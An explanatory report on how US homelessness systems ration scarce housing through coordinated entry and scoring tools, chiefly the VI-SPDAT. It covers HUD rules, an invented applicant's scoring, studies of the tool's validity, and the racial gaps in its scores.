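# Whose objectives govern the scoring tools that ration housing for homeless people

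## How is scarce housing for homeless people rationed?

In the United States, local agencies ration subsidised housing by ranking homeless people. Staff interview people or look them up in government records, then offer the few vacancies to those near the top of the list. Most areas use a score to help order the list. Before anyone can build a score, someone has to decide whether it should help keep people alive, end the longest spells of homelessness, reduce costs for hospitals and jails, or serve different groups equally.

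A local body called the Continuum of Care (CoC) plans an area's homelessness services and applies for money from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). It also runs coordinated entry, the shared local process for assessing homeless people, ranking them and referring them to housing programmes. The CoC is largely a committee of local interests. Its members include charities that run shelters, governments, public housing agencies, hospitals, businesses, developers and police, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuum of Care Program* (2019). Its board needs only one member who is or has been homeless.

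Those programmes come in three main types. Permanent supportive housing (PSH) is subsidised housing without a time limit, combined with services, for people with a disability. Rapid rehousing (RRH) offers short-term help with the rent and a case manager. Transitional housing is temporary, and residents should move on within 24 months. The current federal text, eCFR's *§ 578.3 Definitions*, counts RRH as permanent housing alongside PSH because the tenant holds a renewable lease of at least a year. The difference between the two is still very large for someone too ill to work, because only PSH subsidises the rent without a time limit.

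There is far too little housing for homeless people. *HUD 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report Finds First Reduction in Overall Homelessness* (Gonzalez Rice and Calabro, 2026) reports that HUD counted 745,652 homeless people on one night in January 2025. Of these, 155,750 were chronically homeless, which under the federal definition means they had a disability and had been homeless for a long time or repeatedly. That was the highest number on record, and 96,711 of these chronically homeless people were living outside shelters. Using the same HUD data, Soucy and Moses calculate in *Top 5 Immediate Takeaways from HUD's Primary Annual Report on Homelessness* that homelessness programmes have housing units for 9.5 percent of people in need, and that on the day of the count there was enough permanent supportive housing (PSH) for at most 32 percent of chronically homeless people. They write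 for an advocacy group that wants more funding, but the direction of the trend is clear. PSH capacity has grown by 43.6 percent since 2013, while the number of chronically homeless individuals has risen by 81 percent, according to MyChesCo's *The Latest Homelessness Report Contains One Unexpected Turn*.

Vacancies are even scarcer than units, because when a tenancy goes well and the tenant stays, the unit doesn't open up for someone else. Soucy and Moses count 354,397 formerly chronically homeless people living in permanent supportive housing, and find that 96 percent of those placed there either stay or leave for other housing.

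### What the federal rules require

HUD introduced the duty to assess people in a standard way in *Homeless Emergency Assistance and Rapid Transition to Housing* (2012), the interim rule of 31 July 2012 that created the framework for today's CoCs. Under 24 CFR 578.7(a)(8), reproduced in HUD's *CoC Interim Rule Excerpt* (2020), each CoC must set up and run a "centralized or coordinated assessment system" that provides a first full assessment of what housing and services people need. Paragraph (a)(9) requires the CoC to write down and consistently follow its policies for deciding which eligible people get transitional housing, RRH and PSH. The definitions in the eCFR also require the system to include "a comprehensive and standardized assessment tool".

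None of these provisions names a tool or specifies what it should measure. The programme's four stated purposes in the Code of Federal Regulations do not settle this either. They include a communitywide commitment to ending homelessness, quick rehousing and the greatest possible self-sufficiency, but the Code does not rank them, and they would often conflict. A CoC that wants to rehouse as many people as possible quickly would start with those who need the least help.

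HUD filled part of this gap with two notices. The first, CPD-16-11, issued on 25 July 2016, is the *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness and Other Vulnerable Homeless Persons* (2016). It dealt only with PSH and explicitly aimed to put first the people who had been homeless longest and had the most severe service needs. HUD complained that many communities still housed people first come, first served, or picked the tenants most likely to succeed and screened out those with the highest needs. Those practices served other objectives, the first by rewarding people who signed up early and the second by protecting a provider's results.

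This policy centred on chronic homelessness. Since 2005 HUD had encouraged CoCs to reserve new PSH for chronically homeless people, and the Obama administration had aimed to end chronic homelessness by 2015, a target later moved to 2017. The current definition of chronic homelessness comes from a final rule published on 4 December 2015 and in force since 15 January 2016. To qualify, a person must have a disability and be living in a shelter, a safe haven (a small residence for people with severe mental illness) or a place not meant for habitation. They must also have lived that way for 12 months without a break, or on at least four occasions in the last three years that add up to 12 months.

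CPD-16-11 was guidance. HUD "strongly encouraged" CoCs to adopt its order of priority, which bound housing providers only once their CoC had written it into its local standards. CoCs did have a financial incentive to adopt it, since those that had adopted the 2014 version had earned points for doing so in HUD's funding competition.

The second notice, CPD-17-01, covers coordinated entry as a whole and does impose requirements. HUD published it on 23 January 2017 and gave CoCs until 23 January 2018 to comply. Accounts of these dates differ, partly because HUD first gave the deadline as 4 July 2017, which it later corrected in a mailing to CoCs (HUD, 2017). HUD's training slides of March 2017, *Notice Establishing Additional Requirements for Coordinated Entry* (2017), set out the requirements. CoCs must use the same assessment approach at every access point, give priority to people with the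 most severe service needs or the highest vulnerability, put specific criteria in writing, and provide a way to appeal. Assessors may not force people to disclose a particular diagnosis. HUD leaves each CoC to define "most severe" through "community-established principles", and in the slides it tells CoCs to ask what the term means locally.

HUD withdrew the 2016 notice and its 2014 predecessor on 21 November 2025 (*Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness*, 2025). In guidance dated 16 June 2026, HUD (2026) confirmed that the 2017 notice, CPD-17-01, "remains effective" and told CoCs to set priorities for PSH according to local needs. HUD also described the old policy as a requirement that all PSH be reserved for chronically homeless people, and criticized the 2016 notice for restricting local choice. The text of the 2016 notice does not support this account,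 although a project's grant agreement could reserve its beds for them, and often did.

### One applicant, from intake to lease

Ruth, an invented applicant, is 54 and has a chronic lung disease. Over the past three years she has spent five months in her car, five in a shelter and four in her car again, with stays of several weeks on her sister's sofa in between. She dislikes hospitals and has been to an emergency room once. Between her first interview and a lease, other people's objectives can affect her case at six points: the target outcome, the weights, the eligibility filter, the cut-off, the tie-breaker and the exception.

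Ruth first goes through intake. Depending on the area, she might go to a central office, call a hotline, or meet a mobile team of caseworkers; *Coordinated Entry Data and System Performance* lists five such models. A worker records her history and circumstances, but how much they ask varies widely. In King County, which includes Seattle, the *Assessment* page of the regional homelessness authority (KCRHA) lists homelessness history, disability, income, household type and pregnancy, plus a two-question triage tool and a form about housing needs. In March 2022, KCRHA stopped using the VI-SPDAT, a longer scored survey that became the most common tool in the country. Anything the worker doesn't ask about and can't find in a database won't affect Ruth's score.

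A *target outcome* is the recorded event that a scoring tool is built to predict. It stands in for the objective, which is what the allocation rule is meant to achieve. Suppose Ruth's county wants to prevent deaths. Deaths are fairly rare, so the tool's designers might choose to predict emergency hospital visits, which are common and leave a record. The two overlap only partly. Ruth has just one visit on file, though her lung condition may well kill her. Jail bookings have a further problem as a target outcome, since they reflect what the police did as well as what the person did. Surveys that simply add up points may have no target outcome, only a list of things their designers took for signs of need, which makes it harder to check whether the surveys work.

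HUD's 2016 notice shows how easily the aim of helping the people in most danger can become the aim of saving money. It allowed a person to count as having severe service needs because of heavy use of emergency rooms, jails and psychiatric facilities, or because of serious health problems. CoCs could also borrow the criteria that Medicaid agencies use to find "high-need, high cost beneficiaries". Finding the patients who cost Medicaid most is a sensible way to save it money, but whether this also finds the people in most danger is an empirical question. HUD accepted either a standardised assessment or a match against administrative data (records that agencies already hold) as a way to establish severe needs, and local tools have since used both.

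Next come the *weights*, the number of points each fact is worth. Imagine a crude tool with two ingredients:

score = (a × months homeless) + (b × emergency visits)

Ruth has waited 14 months and made one hospital visit. Dale, another invented applicant, has waited six months and made eight visits. If a, the weight on months, and b, the weight on visits, are both 1, Ruth scores 15 and Dale 14. If the county doubles b, Ruth scores 16 and Dale 22. The first version favours people who have waited longest, and the second favours those who use hospitals most. Data can't settle which is right until somebody has chosen the objective. Real tools use more factors, and the choice often belongs to a small group. In Chicago, according to All Chicago, a Coordinated Entry Leadership Team may change the scoring, although the factors behind it are supposed to stay the same.

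Objectives can also change quickly. During the pandemic, HUD's *Changes to Coordinated Entry Prioritization to Support and Respond to COVID-19* urged CoCs to speed up housing for people at high risk of complications from the virus, so lung disease could temporarily count for more than it had before.

Then someone checks whether Ruth is eligible, and this *eligibility filter* can override her score. PSH requires a disability, which she has and can document, but many PSH beds accept only chronically homeless people, and Ruth does not qualify. She has been homeless for 14 months in total but never for 12 without a break, so the definition requires four separate occasions, and she has had three. For one of these reserved beds, someone with a lower score but a fourth occasion would go ahead of her. For an unreserved bed, the order that HUD recommended in 2016 would put her in the first group,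 disabled people with fewer than four occasions but at least 12 months in total, provided the assessor judged her needs severe.

If she passes, Ruth joins the waitlist, where the county needs a cut-off. *Understand the Prioritization and Data Connection* describes two ways to set it. Under static prioritisation, the county uses the score to assign each person to a programme type, and they queue for it however few units there are. The most vulnerable people often wait longest, because everyone with a high score is waiting for the same scarce units. Dynamic prioritisation bases the cut-off on supply. If the county expects 40 vacancies across all its programmes in the coming months, it draws a pool of about 40 people from the top of the list and tries to place them in whatever comes up. Ruth, at number 55, would join a long queue under static prioritisation but would be left out of the pool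 under dynamic prioritisation. Being left out would give her a more accurate idea of her chances. With dynamic prioritisation, someone in the pool who needs PSH may also be offered RRH instead, because that is what is available.

If 400 people are scored from 1 to 10, an average of 40 share each score, so the tie-breaker can decide as much as the score itself. Breaking ties by months spent homeless would help Ruth. Using the date of assessment would return people with equal scores to the first-come, first-served queue that HUD objected to in 2016.

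At referral, coordinated entry staff match a person to a particular vacancy. They may make an exception for someone whose score is too low by putting that person forward at a case conference, a meeting to discuss individuals. HUD's 2017 slides list case conferencing as one way a CoC might prioritise people, alone or combined with a scoring tool. A caseworker who has heard Ruth struggle for breath could argue for her there, but an applicant without such a caseworker has nobody to do so. Since an amendment in November 2016, the Code of Federal Regulations has also required CoCs to include in their standards a priority for emergency transfers, which protect tenants in danger from domestic or sexual violence. Some projects serve a particular population, such as people with serious mental illness, and take the highest-ranked person from that group, passing over Ruth.

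If she is offered a unit but has moved her car and nobody can find her, the provider need not keep the unit empty indefinitely, and staff may refer the next household. If she turns the offer down, her place on the list depends on the CoC's written policy on refusals. She enrols in the programme and has a home only once she has accepted the offer, produced her documents and signed a lease.

This sorting does not change the number of homes. Seattle/King County Coordinated Entry's *CE Background and Process* says that coordinated entry "does not fund, create, or provide housing units", and the same is true of any score used within it. If 400 people are waiting for 40 vacancies, 360 will go without, however good the scoring tool is. A better score might mean that fewer of those 360 die, or that fewer have been outside for years. But if a change in the weights moves Ruth from 55th place to 35th,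 it pushes somebody else out of the top 40.

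## What did the most widely used survey count as need?

HUD required CoCs to use a standard assessment tool but left them to choose one. Many chose the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a free survey that two private organisations released in 2013. CoCs that used the survey also adopted its makers' idea of need.

The VI-SPDAT combined two earlier tools. Community Solutions, a non-profit, owned the Vulnerability Index, which grew out of research into deaths among homeless people. Outreach workers used it on the street to find people who were medically fragile and had been homeless for a long time. OrgCode Consulting, a for-profit firm, owned the SPDAT, a longer assessment for intake and case management. OrgCode (2023) says the SPDAT helps frontline workers plan the support that will keep a person housed and decide who gets scarce supportive housing.

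Those objectives can favour different people. A man with liver failure may be close to death but able to keep a flat, while a healthy 30-year-old who has lost three tenancies through drinking is in the opposite position. The makers merged the Vulnerability Index with a short pre-screening version of the SPDAT. OrgCode and Community Solutions wrote in the form for the second version, *Vulnerability Index* (2015), that the survey covers both "current vulnerability and future housing stability". The survey adds the two into one number.

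The two organisations wrote nearly all the questions themselves, though trauma specialists wrote the one on abuse. They say they drew on almost 300 articles, reports, assessment tools and data sets, and consulted hundreds of people who had been homeless. For the second version they also surveyed existing users and took advice from senior government officials. A CoC could add questions, but under Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) it could not change a scored question without the owners' consent. HUD had not formally approved the survey. A charity and a consultancy had therefore largely decided what "most severe" meant wherever a CoC relied on the score.

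In a 2021 statement, OrgCode said the survey's makers first wrote it for Registry Weeks, local drives to survey homeless people during Community Solutions' 100,000 Homes Campaign, and did not foresee its role in coordinated entry. Then CoCs needed a tool to satisfy HUD, and this one was free, required no training and was already in use elsewhere. By July 2014, 13 vendors of homelessness databases had built it into their software. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) reports that CoCs in at least 39 states and the District of Columbia were using it by 2015. The makers' partial list of users that year included New York City, Los Angeles, Chicago, Pittsburgh and the whole of Michigan.

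### Seventeen points

The 2015 form for single adults has 27 numbered questions that call for a yes, a no or a one-word answer. The makers expected an interview to take under seven minutes, but officials in Allegheny County found that it could take up to 45, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020). Scores range from 0 to 17. The form recommends no housing intervention for people who score 0 to 3, an assessment for rapid re-housing for those who score 4 to 7, and an assessment for permanent supportive housing for those who score 8 or more.

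Scoring Ruth, the invented applicant with lung disease, requires a few more facts about her. She lost her last home when the rent went up, and she still owes the landlord money. She has unpaid parking fines, and twice in the past six months police have told her to move her car. Her one emergency room visit was also in those six months. She skips doses from her inhaler to make it last. She sings in a church choir.

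| Section and topic | What earns the one point | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the survey: age | 60 or older | 54: **0** |
| History: sleeping place | Usually sleeps outside shelters, transitional housing and safe havens | Car: **1** |
| History: duration | Homeless for a year or more without a break, or four or more times | Over a year since her last stable home: **1** |
| Risks: emergency services | Four or more contacts in six months | One hospital visit, two police contacts: **0** |
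| Risks: harm | Attacked since becoming homeless, or threatened or tried to harm self or others in the past year | No: **0** |
| Risks: legal | Legal trouble that could bring jail or fines, or make renting harder | Parking fines: **1** |
| Risks: exploitation | Others force or trick the person into things, or the person does risky things such as sharing needles | No: **0** |
| Daily life: money | Somebody thinks the person owes them money, or the person has no income | Former landlord: **1** |
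| Daily life: activities | No planned activities that bring happiness | Choir: **0** |
| Daily life: self-care | Cannot manage basics such as washing and eating | Manages: **0** |
| Daily life: relationships | A breakdown, abuse, or eviction through family or friends helped cause the homelessness | Rent rise: **0** |
| Wellness: physical health | "Yes" to any of six questions | Lung disease, avoids doctors: **1** |
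| Wellness: substance use | Drink or drugs have cost the person housing, or will make it hard to keep | No: **0** |
| Wellness: mental health | Mental illness, head injury or another impairment has threatened the person's housing, or the person needs help to live alone | No: **0** |
| Wellness: all three | A point for physical health, substance use and mental health | No: **0** |
| Wellness: medication | Doesn't take prescribed medicine, or misuses or sells it | Skips doses: **1** |
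| Wellness: trauma | Abuse or other trauma caused the current homelessness | No: **0** |
| **Total** | **17** | **6** |

Ruth's point for duration of homelessness depends on the interviewer. One of the questions behind it is how long ago she last lived in "permanent stable housing", which her sister's sofa was not, and the 2014 manual explicitly counted sofa-surfing as homelessness. But under the federal definition of chronic homelessness, her stays on the sofa broke up her time without a home, so an interviewer with that definition in mind might withhold the point and give her a 5.

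With 6 points, Ruth falls in the range for RRH, which provides only temporary help with rent. Two more points would put her in the range for PSH. She would get them if a police officer moved her on once more and the choir disbanded. If her lungs got much worse, she would get no extra points for physical health because she already has that point.

This follows from the survey's main value judgement, that need means trouble in many areas of life. How bad the trouble is in any one area hardly matters. Ten years on the street earn the same point as one, and forty emergency room visits earn the same point as four. The makers knew this would produce odd cases. In the manual they explained that a chronically homeless person might score only high enough for RRH because they had a few severe problems, or because the local system had failed to house them. Scoring need this way makes sense if the point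 of PSH is to support people whose problems make each other worse, but much less sense if the objective is to prevent deaths, since one disease is enough to kill someone.

The survey also gives equal weight to things few people would consider equal. Having no enjoyable activities planned counts for as much as having attempted suicide. For the emergency services point, interviewers add up six kinds of contact over six months: emergency room visits, ambulance trips, hospital admissions, calls to crisis services, conversations with police, and stays in a cell. Being told by an officer to move along therefore counts as much towards the threshold of four contacts as a hospital admission. Saving money had some influence here too. The makers wrote in the manual that the ambulance question was ultimately about "any incident where a cost is incurred".

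The makers also changed how much deadly illness counts in the second version. The first version was scored out of 20 and gave a separate point for each of four medical histories: kidney disease, liver disease, HIV or AIDS, and cold injuries such as frostbite. Cancer, heart disease and emphysema counted only towards a bonus for people who were physically ill, mentally ill and using drugs or alcohol. The second version gives a single point for all physical health problems, and a person can also earn it by being pregnant or by avoiding help when sick. This was fairer to someone with heart disease, but someone with failing kidneys, a failing liver and HIV went from three points to one. The makers described the medical questions as "refined". Whether or not they intended it, the change moved the survey away from the purpose of its parent survey, which was to find people at risk of dying.

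Allegheny County complained that it could find little information on how the makers had set the weights. The makers insisted in the manual that there was "absolutely nothing arbitrary" about the questions. That may be true of the questions, but research showing that debt and liver disease both matter does not justify giving them equal weight.

### How well did the score work?

The VI-SPDAT had no target outcome, so researchers who wanted to test it had to choose one. Brown and colleagues (2018) chose a return to homeless services in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, which used the records of 1,495 people who took the first version between 2014 and 2016 in one Midwestern county. Among people who had found permanent housing, the score did not significantly predict who would return. The type of housing did, and people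 in rapid re-housing or unsubsidised housing had a higher risk. The study tested for returns to services rather than deaths, so a survey could fail this test and still identify the people in most danger.

The same study found that 89 percent of the people who took the survey twice got a different score the second time, according to Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018). That figure exaggerates the problem, because even a one-point change counts as a different score and people's lives change between interviews. But near a cut-off, one point can decide which kind of housing a person is considered for. A more awkward result for the survey's makers was that having a health condition was sometimes associated with lower measured vulnerability.

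Allegheny County tested how well the VI-SPDAT predicted three events in the year after an assessment: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Its research data covered 5,531 assessments of 4,350 people between January 2016 and March 2017. The county measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen applicant who had the event than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The VI-SPDAT scored between 55 and 59 percent on all three events, for Black and white applicants alike, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020). The county's replacement, a model that predicts these events from government records, scored between 72 and 85 percent.

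The comparison was not entirely fair, because the county had built its model to predict these events and the survey's makers had not. The county was also publishing the figures to explain why it was switching. But the VI-SPDAT asks about emergency rooms and jail, and people who have used both recently are more likely to use them again, so one would expect it to do better than 55 to 59 percent. The scoring probably explains part of the failure, because it reduces all of that history to one point.

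Later studies have mostly been unfavourable. One used Utah records from August 2014 to October 2022, including those of 7,169 people who took the VI-SPDAT. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), a housing advocacy group's summary of the study, reports that the survey had poor internal reliability, meaning that its questions did not consistently measure one thing. The full SPDAT did better, perhaps because its assessors have to be trained. Scores were also more consistent when the same worker did both interviews, and agreement dropped most when six months to a year had passed between them. Poor internal reliability is not surprising in a survey that combines illness, debts and police contacts, and a good checklist can contain unrelated items. But it undermines the idea that someone who scores 9 has more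 of a single quality called vulnerability than someone who scores 6.

Fackler and Cronley (2025), in *The Reliability and Validity of the VI-Spdat*, reviewed nine studies and concluded that the tool lacked stability, reliability and validity. Its scores were only weakly related to physical health, mental health, trauma and quality of life, and in several of the studies white people scored higher than people of colour. Moses and Oliva, however, cite a study of the version for young people in which scores did predict who would return to homelessness.

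Housing itself seems to matter far more than the score. In *Chronically Inaccurate*, Rehn (2026) analysed 57,767 Utah records covering the whole SPDAT family. People who received no housing voucher returned to a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 841 days for those who received rapid re-housing and 1,522 for those who received permanent supportive housing. The housing wasn't assigned at random, so some of this gap may reflect who was chosen, but the gap is very large.

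### From conversation to ranking

The makers' main defence is that CoCs misused the survey. The makers designed it for triage, and in the 2014 manual they compared it to the nurse who decides which emergency patients the doctor should see first, with the full SPDAT as the doctor. If CoCs had used it that way, Ruth's score of 6 would only have started a longer conversation, in which a trained worker could have looked at her records and found out how ill she was. The cut-offs on the form do recommend only an assessment for a type of housing, not the housing itself.

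The makers of the VI-SPDAT offered it to communities that were too busy to give everyone a full SPDAT, which staff could use only after training that OrgCode charged for. The communities that most needed a quick survey were therefore the least able to follow it with the full assessment. The manual recommended using both tools, but allowed communities to start with the VI-SPDAT alone and refer people to housing based on their scores, though it warned that this was less precise. For borderline cases, it recommended a fuller assessment and told communities not to let case managers use their discretion, because that would undermine consistency.

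Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) studied records from 16 communities between 2015 and 2018 and found that the communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when matching people to housing.

*These Are Not the Droids You Are Looking For*, published by Community Solutions in October 2016, warned of "the Robot Trap", the hope that a survey could "eliminate the need for human judgment in housing decisions". It pointed out that the last three letters of the survey's name stand for "decision assistance tool". It told communities to consider other facts, such as how long a person had been homeless, and to keep checking their own data and adjusting their priorities.

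It was good advice, but it came three years after the survey's release and was hard to reconcile with the manual's warning against discretion. The manual had reason to warn against it, because, as Moses and Oliva point out, before standard tools a person's chances could depend largely on which caseworker they got, and any prejudice the caseworker had went unchecked. Applying a score strictly protects people from this, but it also leaves Ruth with one point for her lungs. The makers wanted both consistency and judgement, but never gave communities a rule for choosing between them when they conflicted.

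Allegheny County found that after telling a stranger about suicide attempts, drug use and sex work, people often scored high enough to join the waiting list but never high enough to get housing. Under the manual, people who refused to answer a question generally got no point for it, which gave them a reason to disclose more, and possibly to exaggerate.

### The makers give up on it

OrgCode released a third version in spring 2020, this time without Community Solutions. The form, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), first covers whether a person can, on most days, find a safe place to sleep, a toilet, a shower, food, water, clean clothes and storage. It gives one point if any of these is missing. Few communities switched to it.

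That December, OrgCode announced in *The Time Seems Right* that it wanted to phase out the survey. It called for a new tool designed with equity in mind and said it would no longer promote or defend the old one. It did not want communities to stop using the survey at once, since so many local databases and procedures depended on it, and it expected the transition to take a year or two.

In its 2021 statement, OrgCode gave as further reasons that communities had ignored its guidance on how to use the survey and that arguments about the tool had become a distraction from housing people. OrgCode agreed with critics that the survey wasn't designed with racial or gender equity in mind, but said its advisers had told it that using race or gender as a criterion would break fair housing law. It also objected that most critics had never contacted it and that some had applied findings about one version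 to all of them. It conceded that giving the survey away without compulsory training was "potentially a mistake". By then it had stopped supporting the first two versions. It promised to support the third only until 2022, but kept the full SPDAT.

The survey remained in use after that support ended. In January 2025, it was still the last part of San Diego's triage process and one of several factors in deciding who got rapid re-housing and permanent supportive housing, according to *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025). San Bernardino County had the third version on its website in November 2024. There is much less evidence for 2026. Rehn described the SPDAT family as "widely used" that January, but the study's records end in 2022.

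## Do scores differ by race, and is the difference a bias?

White adults tend to score higher on the VI-SPDAT than Black adults, and a higher score moves a person up the list for housing. The gap could mean that the survey favours white people, or that the white people who become homeless are, on average, in worse health than the Black people who do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what happened to people after their interviews, but most of the studies had only the scores.

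### How large is the gap?

The most detailed figures come from Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*. They collected surveys from 2014 to 2018 in Portland, Seattle and Tacoma on the West Coast, and in Roanoke, Virginia. They left Tacoma out of the pooled results because it used its own variant of the survey. In the other three areas, 9,815 white single adults averaged 9.16 points out of 17, and 8,978 single adults of colour averaged 8.71.

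A difference of less than half a point is small compared with the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation was 3.9), but it matters more at the cut-off. Among white adults, 63.4 percent scored 8 or more, the range for PSH, compared with 57.9 percent of adults of colour. The study reports that people of colour were "32% less likely" to get a high score, but this confuses odds with likelihood. The odds of a high score were 1.32 times as high for white people. Going by the percentages, people of colour were about 9 percent less likely to reach 8 points.

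The category "people of colour" also combines groups with different scores. Black adults averaged 8.39, so the gap between them and white adults was wider than the gap for people of colour as a whole. American Indian and Alaska Native adults averaged 10.83, the highest of any group. The gap also varied by place. The odds of reaching 8 points were 16 percent lower for people of colour than for white people in Portland's county, and 47 percent lower in Roanoke. White families had a slightly higher average than families of colour, but they were not significantly more likely to reach the PSH range (55.5 percent against 53.0 percent).

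The fact that the gap for single adults appeared in every community doesn't show that the survey itself is partly responsible, although Wilkey and colleagues argued that it does. People in Seattle could be as reluctant as people in Roanoke to tell a stranger about drug use, and a real difference in health could exist in both cities.

The Markup obtained more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys going back to 2016 through public records requests and reported the results in *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*. In 2021, 39 percent of white adults aged 25 and over fell in the top priority group, compared with 35 percent of Latino adults and 33 percent of Black adults. The gap was much wider among people under 25, who took a different version of the survey. In that age group, 67 percent of white people, 56 percent of Latino people and 46 percent of Black people were in the top priority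 group.

Courtney Cronley, who co-wrote the review of nine studies, looked at race and gender together in her own research, which she summarised for Homeless Hub (2021). White women had the highest scores, followed by white men, Black women and Black men. Black and white women were about equally likely to say that trauma had made them homeless, but white women still scored higher. That doesn't prove bias, because the trauma question is worth only one point and the women may have differed on the other 16. Her statistical model also seems to point the other way, since being Black predicted a higher score once the model accounted for trauma and gender. This is possibly because people who report trauma tend to score points on other questions too, and white people were one and a half times as likely as Black people to report it.

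A gap like this matters if communities follow the cut-offs, and Petry and colleagues found that they generally did. In their data, single adults who scored 8 or more but went into rapid re-housing returned to homelessness at three times the rate of those who went into permanent supportive housing. Someone who should score 8 but scores 7 may well face the same risk.

### When is a gap a bias?

In each of three hypothetical towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar, staff survey 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, then count who comes to serious harm over the next two years. In this simplified example, nobody gets housing during that time.

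| Town and group | High scores | Came to harm | Came to harm after a low score | Share of those harmed whom the survey missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, white | 400 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Alder, Black | 300 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Birch, white | 400 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Birch, Black | 300 | 250 | 130 | 52% |
| Cedar, white | 350 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Cedar, Black | 350 | 300 | 150 | 50% |

Scores in Alder and Birch are identical, and white people score higher in both towns. In Alder, white people also come to harm more often, and the survey misses the same share of each group. In Birch, equal numbers of Black and white people come to harm, but the survey misses 30 more Black people than white people. Anyone who had only the scores, as Wilkey and colleagues and The Markup did, couldn't tell the two towns apart.

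Wilkey and colleagues found no significant racial difference in which families reached the PSH range, but this does not show that the survey was fair to those families. Cedar has no racial gap in scores, yet its survey misses half of the Black people who come to harm.

Even Alder's survey fails one reasonable test. Among people with low scores, 20 percent of white people (120 out of 600) come to harm, compared with 11 percent of Black people (80 out of 700), so a low score understates the danger to white people. When two groups face different risks, an imperfect survey generally can't pass both tests, and someone has to decide which kind of error matters more.

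### Los Angeles runs the test

Researchers from two universities, USC and UCLA, had the data to find out whether Los Angeles was more like Alder or Birch. They published the results in 2023 in CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement*, the report of a project to improve the city's survey. They took 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments from July 2015 to October 2018 and linked them to county records for the following two years. A person counted as having come to harm if the records showed any of these:

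- an emergency visit or inpatient stay at a county hospital
- a mental health crisis stay
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- a death recorded by the coroner

They focused on the people the survey missed, because those people may lose their chance of housing. Since the VI-SPDAT gives a range of scores, they counted each miss by degree, averaging 1 − p over everyone who came to harm, where p is the probability of harm implied by the person's score. Someone with a p of 0.4 who later came to harm would count as 60 percent missed.

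Among people who came to harm, the survey missed about 54 percent of white people, 57.3 percent of Latino people and 60.0 percent of Black people on this measure. It missed 60.8 percent of Black men and 58.3 percent of Black women. The rate for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders was higher still, at 62.6 percent, but there were only 127 of them in the test sample.

Some misses are unavoidable. A model that used far more information, about 100 items from the survey and county records, still had a miss rate of 42 percent. The VI-SPDAT predicted poorly for everyone, and worse for Black and Latino people. Its overall accuracy was 54 percent on the measure Allegheny County used, where random guessing scores 50 percent.

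The researchers also had to account for the effect of housing itself, which the invented towns leave out. Housing may prevent harm, and Black people in Los Angeles had received it at higher rates than others, so their records might make them look safer than they would have been without it. The researchers estimated what would have happened to housed people without housing, using three different assumptions about how much it helps. The gap between Black and white people stayed between 5.8 and 6.1 percentage points.

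This is the best evidence that the VI-SPDAT understated Black people's need, but it depends on what counts as harm. If police book Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the records will show more Black people as harmed, including some in fairly good health. The survey would give these healthier people low scores, and the test would count those scores as errors.

The researchers considered using deaths alone as the target outcome, but noted that their records included only some deaths and that the people who had died were much more likely to be white than people in coordinated entry. If the objective were to prevent those deaths, higher average scores for white people might be correct. The same survey could therefore be biased against Black people when used to predict jail and hospital use, but not when used to predict death.

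### What might cause it?

The most common explanation is that Black people disclose less. Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that stigmatising questions may make Black people more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or police. Garrett Grainger and Erin Gaede heard a similar explanation when they interviewed 35 managers from 28 US homelessness systems in spring 2022. In Grainger's account for the Housing Studies Association, one manager said that Black men who head households won't answer questions about their wellbeing because they see answering as a weakness.

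The answers that Wilkey and colleagues analysed fit this explanation fairly well. The largest gaps were on the most sensitive subjects. Compared with white people, single adults of colour had 38 percent lower odds of getting the point for substance use and 33 percent lower odds for mental health. They were more likely to get the points for sleeping outside, having no enjoyable activities and being unable to manage basics such as washing.

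They also had 18 percent lower odds of getting the point for legal trouble. Given how heavily US police focus on Black people, it is hard to believe that they had fewer legal problems, though the question also covers fines. But the gap for drinking, drugs and mental illness could be real. Wilkey and colleagues had no hospital or jail records to check the answers against.

A second explanation is that the survey gives people points for having used services. To earn a point for skipping prescribed medicine, a person needs a doctor to prescribe it. Somebody who distrusts hospitals, or can't get to one, may be just as ill and score lower. One of Grainger's managers made this objection about the question on medical care. Single adults of colour did have 25 percent lower odds of earning the emergency services point and 21 percent lower odds of earning the medication point. People can earn the physical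 health point by avoiding help when sick, but this makes up for the lost points only if they haven't already earned it another way.

The Los Angeles researchers found some evidence that part of the racial gap came from the survey makers' decision to give every topic one point. They kept people's old answers and changed only how many points each was worth, choosing the weights that best predicted harm. This cut the gap between Black and white people from 5.9 points to 2.2, but opened a gap of 3.8 points against people aged 60 and over. They then altered some of the records used to set the weights, which brought the racial gaps below one point but lost some accuracy. In the reweighted survey, the answer worth the most points was having spent more than 24 hours in police detention.

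Less encouragingly, the gap closed because the miss rate rose more for white people, from about 54 percent to 60.6, than for Black people, from 60.0 percent to 61.3. Fairness, as the researchers measured it, therefore improved without any improvement for Black people. The new version isn't necessarily worse at finding people in danger, because the miss rate depends partly on how widely a tool spreads its scores, and overall accuracy improved from 54 percent to 60.

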